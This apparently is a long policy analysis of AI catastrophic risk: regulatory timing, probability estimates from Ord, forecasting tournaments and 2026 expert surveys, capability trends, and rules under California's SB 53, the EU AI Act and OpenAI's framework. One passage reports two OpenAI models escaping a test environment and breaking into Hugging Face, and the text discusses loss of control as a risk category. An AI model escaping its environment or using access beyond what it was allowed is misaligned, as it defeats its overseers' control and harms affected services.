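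Stratfor objects that restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. This is Brundage's problem of cooperation between countries. In his 2017 workshop, the group that imagined a world with high security concerns and little cooperation wrote "Export controls, travel controls?" in its notes. Experts had therefore thought of such controls nine years earlier, which left plenty of time to discuss what rules should govern them. This does not show that scenario planning can predict events, because four groups were writing down ideas and some were likely to come true.

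### When consequences arrive faster than corrections

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a talk in Washington, Maynard (2023) compared how long a technology's consequences take to appear with how long people need to find solutions. People can proceed by trial and error if the consequences take much longer to appear than the solutions take to find, but if the consequences appear faster, one problem may worsen another before anyone has solved the first. Maynard asked whether AI's consequences could appear faster than society can find solutions, at least through conventional policymaking.

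Suppose the number of victims of a new kind of AI fraud doubles every month. A regulator that takes a month to respond will face twice the original number, but one that takes a year will face 4,096 times as many. If the number doubled only once a year, the slower regulator would face only twice the original number. A delay that is tolerable for one technology can therefore be disastrous for another whose harms grow faster.

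According to ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement*, past innovations always moved faster than their consequences for society. That delay has not always helped societies respond. The climate effects of burning coal built up over more than a century, and countries have still not corrected them. Slow consequences give people time to respond, but they also give industries that profit from the technology time to grow, as Collingridge warned. Maynard's comparison of AI with past innovations is more useful for particular harms than for AI as a whole, because a hacking tool can do damage within hours, while a change in how children learn may take years to notice.

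In June 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew models that were already in use, which suggests that a government can act quickly enough against some harms. The withdrawal also qualifies Maynard's remark that people cannot stop transformative AI and can only steer it, because one country can at least stop a particular release for a time, even if work continues elsewhere.

Consultation takes months. The SPICE test was still awaiting approval 11 months after its panel met, and OpenAI's staged release took nine months. If the government has at most 30 days with a model before release, it can run technical tests but would struggle to recruit members of the public, explain the issues to them and take their views into account.

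Maynard proposes "agile regulation", in which regulators would keep pace with an industry and learn as the technology changes. But rules that officials can change quickly are also easy to abuse, and case-by-case decisions like those of June 2026 are about as agile as regulation can be. A better approach is for citizens and experts to take their time discussing questions such as how much help with hacking is too much, or who should get early access, before a particular model is ready. A permanent review body could then apply their conclusions within 30 days and publish its reasons. This is what Guston meant by building a capacity to respond, and the risk thresholds that AI developers now set for themselves are a partial version of it.

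Even a well-prepared government can reverse only some decisions. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days and then restore it because customers used the model through the company's own service, whereas OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 after publishing the weights. Responsiveness after release can therefore work if the model stays on its developer's computers, the harm is visible early, and nobody steals the weights. A dangerous model has to be reviewed before release if its developer plans to publish the weights or if it could do irreparable damage within days, even though there is less evidence at that stage about how people will use it.

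## Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe against other hazards

Governments and companies have to decide how cautious to be about AI before anyone has seen the worst it can do. To help them, researchers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and compare it with the risks from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters. The best-known estimates come from a philosopher's book in 2020, a forecasting tournament in 2022 and two expert surveys in 2026. They range from under 1% to over 20%, in large part because the researchers asked about different events.

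### Ord's table

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the analysis of flawed safety arguments, gave his own estimates of the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. By "unaligned AI" he meant systems whose goals conflict with people's.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
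| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen hazards of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other hazards of human origin | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All hazards together | 1 in 6 |

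Estimates of natural risk have the firmest basis. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1 in 300 chance of wiping them out each century, the chance of their lasting this long would be (299/300)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. Fossils suggest that a typical species lasts about a million years, which implies a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. The selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom raised weakens the argument from human survival, but it matters less for the fossil record of other species.

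Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change are surprisingly low because he counted only existential catastrophes, which exclude disasters that survivors could recover from. He thought places such as New Zealand could probably keep growing food through a nuclear winter. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 mostly reflects what scientists do not know. He estimated a much higher risk from engineered pandemics because the tools for making pathogens were getting cheaper and spreading to more people, and because pathogens had repeatedly escaped from secure laboratories.

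Ord explained his reasoning about AI in an interview the same year. He gave about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and about a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. Both inputs are judgements, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

Ord warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The figures also assume that people will respond as the dangers grow, and if the world carried on as usual, he would have put the total at about one in three. In a 2024 talk, he said that the risk from climate change had since fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen.

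The table was useful because making it required Ord to state how the hazards compared. But it presents a figure based on thousands of centuries of human survival in the same form as one based on a single person's sense of how hard AI will be to control.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected judgements from 170 people instead of relying on one person's. About half were specialists in particular hazards and half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours doing so, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used the results to assess whether faster science is worth its dangers.

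Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of the same type of participant, then in mixed groups, and finally read another group's arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would be answered within a few years. For distant questions, they paid people partly for predicting what other skilled forecasters would answer, because the outcomes might not be known until 2100. This gave people a reason to think carefully, but it also rewarded them for guessing the prevailing opinion, whether or not it was right.

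Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the results in 2023. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for the period to 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
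| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Experts ranked AI as the hazard most likely to kill a tenth of humanity and the most likely to kill nearly everyone. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was more likely to kill nearly everyone. Both groups put the chance of natural disasters other than disease killing even a tenth of humanity below 0.1%, so they agreed with Ord that people now face much more danger from their own technology than from nature.

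The two groups' estimates were closest for nuclear catastrophe, which experts rated twice as likely as superforecasters did. Their estimates differed by a factor of eight for extinction from AI and by a factor of 100 for extinction from an engineered pathogen. Countries have used nuclear weapons in war and come near to using them again, so forecasters have some history to draw on.

Months of debate barely narrowed these gaps, although the organisers had offered rewards for persuasive arguments. Some of the same researchers tried again in 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics putting the chance of a very bad outcome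 from AI at about 30% and the worried group at about 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how quickly the world would change afterwards.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys, which track what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public believe about AI, and why. The panel answered questions about catastrophic risk between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

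The panel used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, which today means more than 800 million deaths, and asked about one that AI directly caused. It also split the question by how fast AI improves up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's forecasts were:

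| Progress to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about twelve in the first column and by five in the two later ones. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists both said that faster progress would leave less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed more about whether anything would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

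The panel also forecast the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. The median expert put it at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. The institute then calculated what share of each person's total came from AI. The median share was about 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

The experts seem to have put the risk of catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war and pandemics, at about five percentage points in both scenarios. In the rapid scenario, subtracting the 10% for AI from the 15% total leaves about five points. In the slow scenario, if the 2% for AI is about 30% of the total, the total is near 7%, which also leaves about five points. These estimates are rough because medians do not combine exactly.

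Some panellists doubted that AI can be separated from the other hazards. They argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Others saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial in their own right. If terrorists use an AI model to design a virus, one researcher may count the deaths under AI and another under engineered pandemics. This choice can change which hazard ranks first, even though the total risk stays the same.

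The panel's other forecasts concerned smaller or different harms:

- **A major harm event.** The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would come by 2035 and one in four that it would come by 2031. They most often expected it to start with AI errors in critical infrastructure or with a cyberattack.
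- **Authoritarianism.** China and Russia are the two authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. If progress is rapid, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them by 2040.
- **Cybercrime.** Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.
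- **Government restrictions.** Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

The US government acted against Anthropic's models two days after the survey closed. The institute did not count this, because the models had already been released, but said it would watch what happened with GPT-5.6. The forecast about authoritarianism is also relevant to existential risk, because Bostrom's definition includes a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

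### The Delphi study

The other 2026 study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, produced far higher figures. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation in which people answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

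For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over five years. The catastrophic level covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harms that are hard to count, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number assessing each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

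The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. Dangerous capabilities, meaning the AI's own capacity for things like deception or weapons design, had the highest estimate at 21.5%. AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21%, the concentration of power at 18%, and competition between developers at 16.6%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary, gives the full list, which ranges from these risks to emotional dependence on chatbots.

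The experts then imagined "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Every risk fell, but five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The first two fell to 12%. Competition between developers dropped furthest among the leading risks, to 7%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described these efforts only briefly, so one expert may have pictured a voluntary code and another a strict licensing law. The falls therefore show that experts think the risks can be reduced, but are weak evidence of which policy would reduce them.

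The experts also judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for acting to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues point out that in dangerous industries the people at risk are not normally the ones responsible for safety. Airline passengers, for example, do not inspect aircraft. But aviation has compulsory standards and liability law to make the responsible people act, and AI has much less of either.

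### Why the two 2026 studies are compatible

The panel's 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 does not contradict the Delphi study's 21.5% chance of one from a single type of risk, because the two define catastrophe differently. The panel counts only events that kill more than 800 million people. The Delphi study's definition includes an event that kills a million people, or one that kills nobody but causes more than $100 billion in losses.

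The cybercrime forecasts suggest that the financial threshold is much easier to reach. Under rapid progress, the median expert expected Americans to lose $50 billion in 2028 and $70 billion in 2031, which would put losses over five years well above $100 billion. Not all of these losses would be due to AI, but a long run of fraud might meet the Delphi study's definition of catastrophic harm without any single event that people would call a global catastrophe.

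The panel also reported medians, whereas the Delphi study reported means. If nine experts put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 91%, the median is 1% but the mean is 10%. Opinions about catastrophe are often this lopsided, and Saeri and colleagues found that their experts differed most over how much probability to give the worst outcomes.

The threshold may not explain the whole difference, though. Multiplying the panel's 62% chance of a major harm event by the one in four chance of its arriving by 2031 gives about 16%. That figure covers harm from any use of AI, with a threshold of only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance to one type of risk alone, with a much higher death threshold. Their scale also counted harms to democracy and privacy, as well as harm that builds up slowly, all of which the panel's question left out. Even so, they were probably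 somewhat more worried than the panel.

It is tempting to add the 24 risks together. Saeri and colleagues did not do so, but the calculation is short. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of catastrophe, the other six each have a 5% chance, and all 24 are independent, then:

P(at least one catastrophe by 2030) = 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 1 − 0.150 × 0.735 ≈ 0.89

The experts' figures were at or above these values, so if the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least about 89%. This is an illustration, not a finding of the study. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for a joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

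The risks also overlap. If an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between developers is more a possible cause of other disasters than a separate disaster. At the opposite extreme, if all the catastrophes came together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The experts' answers are consistent with any chance from 21.5% upwards, though that lower limit is approximate because different people rated different risks.

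### How reliable are elicited probabilities?

Insurers can check a forecast of house fires against thousands of fires, but nobody has a base rate for AI catastrophes, meaning a frequency from past cases. Waiting will not help much, because a catastrophe may leave nobody to check the forecasts, and reaching 2100 safely would barely distinguish between them. Suppose one forecaster gives a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 10%. The first considers a safe outcome 98% likely and the second 90%, so that outcome would favour the first by a ratio of only 1.09, which is hardly any evidence.

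Short-term accuracy has not shown whose estimates of the long-term risk are more reliable. When the tournament's organisers scored its early questions in 2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and people who had done better did not hold systematically higher or lower views of the long-term risk. Both groups had underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did.

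Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. The tournament's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The 2026 panel's figure was lower even for rapid progress, although AI had advanced enormously in between. Many of the tournament's experts already worked on existential risk, whereas the panel recruited more widely. In the Delphi study, some experts nominated themselves, and 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that people may worry most about the risk they have chosen to study. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America.

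The wording of a question can affect estimates even more. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One group gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%, although an outcome with one specific cause cannot be more likely than the same outcome from any cause involving AI. The tournament's organisers found a far bigger effect among the public. The median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered in percentages, and about one in 15 million among those who answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events.

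The Delphi study has the same problem to a lesser degree. When Saeri and colleagues asked all participants to pick the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24, though it had ranked twentieth when specialists rated severity.

In a 2020 paper in the journal *Futures*, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox compared ten ways of quantifying existential risk, from physical models to polls of experts, and found none that was best for every purpose. Their main complaint was that researchers kept repeating figures from poor applications of a method when better ones were available. Seth Baum replied that the easiest methods tend to give the worst results, so better numbers take more work, and that many decisions do not need a probability.

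The 2026 studies address part of this criticism. Both state their thresholds and time limits, and Saeri and colleagues published their data and gave a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. That interval covers only the variation among the experts who answered, not the chance that they are mistaken as a group. The uncertainty from that chance, a form of model uncertainty, is probably much larger.

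Elicited probabilities are therefore more reliable for comparing scenarios than for measuring the risk itself. The finding that risk rises sharply with the speed of progress comes from asking the same people the same question about two scenarios, so any general tendency to worry too much affects both answers. The 10% estimate on its own involves no such comparison, so that tendency could inflate it. Baum's point also applies here, because a government would have good reason to prepare for an AI catastrophe at either 2% or 10%, and the exact figure matters mainly when preparing would mean giving up something large.

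### Which progress scenario fits events?

Someone who gives the rapid scenario probability p and the slow one the rest should put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% + 8% × p. Raising p from 25% to 75% would double the estimate, from 4% to 8%. The world could also end up between the two scenarios, but evidence about the pace of progress affects which of the panel's figures to use.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most. AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve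 an open mathematics problem like those on the Millennium Prize list until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. But most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

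The trend is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons themselves. Cotra (2026) gives an example of how noisy the estimates are in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model scored about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66, and Cotra decided that the forecast was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is fairly close to the forecast, although METR changed the tasks in between.

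These tasks favour AI's strengths. Companies can train models on software and mathematics by checking answers automatically, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in those two subjects. Models' judgement has lagged behind. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

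Evidence from work inside the companies supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's own figures for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if performance on real work improved as fast as test scores, it would be only 18 months behind them. Naam argues that it is improving more slowly and that the gap is growing.

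Progress could still speed up if AI takes over more of the research that improves it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way.

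The slow scenario already looks hard to defend for mathematics and software, where AI does much more than assist. The rapid scenario requires much that has not happened, including AI matching the best humans in physical work and judgement, but more than three years remain for that to happen. Events since 2025 are a good reason to give the rapid scenario more weight than most forecasters did then. They do not test the 2% and 10% estimates, because a panel could be right about how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about how many people it will kill.

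## Writing catastrophic risk into rules for AI developers

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe vary too much to be used to decide whether a company may release a particular model. Since 2024, governments have mostly asked developers to set their own limits, explain them and keep to them. At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to do so, and California and the European Union have since turned parts of that promise into law. These laws require developers to assess catastrophic risks but leave the method to them.

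### From Seoul to Sacramento

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu agreed to publish safety frameworks. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The commitments were voluntary and included no penalty for breaking them. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government.

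California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

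- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

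Fifty deaths is a very low threshold by the standards of catastrophic risk research. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel counted only events that would kill more than 800 million people. A low threshold makes sense in a law, because a company that has to prevent small disasters will probably prevent some large ones too. But the words "single incident" narrow the definition. If AI-run scams took $2,000 each from a million people, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single scam would come near the financial threshold.

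The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

- publish a framework that describes its thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside assessors, and review it every year;
- summarise its risk assessments in a public report when it releases a new model;
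- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but the developer still decides what to promise in it. The developer can even weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but legislators dropped that requirement.

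### The European Union's duties

European law uses the term "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act's *Article 55* describes as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the European market and can spread widely. The impact may come from a model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and includes harms that build up slowly, so it covers much more than California's definition.

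*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model is capable enough to be classed as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code describes a procedure that companies must complete before putting a model on the market:

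1. **Identify the risks.** Every company must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others.
2. **Analyse each one.** The company writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. **Compare the results with risk tiers.** The company defines these tiers beforehand, mainly by what a model can do, and adds a safety margin for errors in the assessment.
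4. **Decide.** If the risks are acceptable, the company may go ahead. If not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw it.

The company itself decides what level of risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the company must set this level in advance, which stops it from relaxing its standards just before a release. The Code also requires the company to finish its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on sale.

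The Code separates the people who take risks from those who check their work. A head of research may be responsible for managing the risks of new models, but another executive who is not responsible for research or products should monitor that work. A board committee or similar body oversees both, and auditors report to it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that this division needs more clarification than the Code's measures on resources and risk culture do, and offers companies a checklist.

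The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, while in California it would risk $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

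| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The company, with input from "trusted actors" | The law defines catastrophe; the company sets capability thresholds | The company, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| If a model crosses it | The company promises not to deploy without adequate safeguards | The company must follow its own framework | The company must reduce the risk before going ahead |
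| Can officials block a release? | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

Legal powers are useful only if a regulator has enough staff to use them. The independent experts who led drafting of the Code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. It had 36 shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

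Officials also depend on companies to tell them what has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A similar break-in that hurt nobody would probably count only if it caused catastrophic damage, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

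### Inside one company's framework

OpenAI described how its safety practices fit the EU Code shortly before enforcement began, according to Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. The company calls its own rules the Preparedness Framework. The version of April 2025 tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For biology it works like this:

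1. **Capability threshold.** A model reaches "High" if it could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training who wanted to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Critical" covers more extreme abilities, such as helping an expert to develop a dangerous new one.
2. **Evaluation.** Staff run automated tests and, where these are not enough, deeper tests with specialists. They write up the results for review.
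3. **Required safeguard.** A High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. These might include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and protecting its weights. A Critical model needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.
4. **Sign-off.** An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

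In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed that threshold. This was a sensible use of the framework, because waiting for proof would have meant releasing the model with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's later law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A company that used only OpenAI's definition could therefore miss risks that the law covers.

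The word "meaningful" is also hard to apply consistently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that phrases like "meaningful uplift" describe the right concern but give regulators nothing to measure. Two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had exceeded the threshold.

### Methods from nuclear engineering

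The EU Code requires "state of the art" methods for modelling and estimating risk but does not name any. The estimate can be a number, a range, or a word such as "moderate". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) finds no universally accepted definition of risk modelling.

Other dangerous industries use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of events, assigns each event a probability and combines the probabilities. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, two such methods, to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex machine.

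A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to its causes. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling only if the main pump and the backup both fail in the same year. The main pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The backup fails if either its motor breaks (6 in 1,000) or its power supply does (4 in 1,000), so its chance of failing is about 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both pumps is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000.

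An event tree starts with a fault and works forward. Suppose that a pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking each year. If it breaks, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. If that fails too, the building lets radiation out one time in ten. The chance of all three happening in a year is one in a million. (All these numbers are invented.)

The result can be badly wrong if the failures share a cause. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flood that disables both pumps, the chance of losing cooling is about eleven times the fault tree's figure. A 1978 review led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the reactor study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. Ord and colleagues later raised a similar problem with the collider calculations.

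Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on AI, cybersecurity and risk, and published their conclusions in September 2026. They explain why the methods used for reactors fit AI poorly. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail because they know its parts and operating conditions. Nobody can do this for an AI system that people use for almost anything. An AI system can also give a wrong answer that looks right, and its developers often cannot tell how it reached the answer. Reactors also have no opponents, whereas criminals who use AI change their methods when defenders respond.

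Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment to deal with some of this. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the adapted method replaces the list of parts with a list of the system's "aspects" in four groups: its capabilities, what it knows, what its setting allows it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors consider how each aspect could cause harm, either because the system does something too well or does it badly.

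To assess an AI system that orders medicines for a hospital, assessors might work forward by asking what would happen if it misread a dose. They might also start with a ward that has run out of insulin and work backward to the access the system would need to cause that. They then place each risk in a band instead of giving it an exact probability, write down their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. This method covers many more dangers than a few famous scenarios would, but assessors still have to use their judgement to choose the bands.

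### How much harm does AI add?

A second method, published by Malcolm Murray and colleagues in 2025, estimates the harm from particular scenarios with and without AI. Yearly harm is the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the damage from each success. Analysts take the figures without AI from past incidents where they can, then ask experts how each figure would change, given a model's test scores.

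The table shows a small example about fraud against companies. All the numbers are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 4% |
| Damage per success | €500,000 | €600,000 |
| **Expected harm per year** | **€10 million** | **€36 million** |

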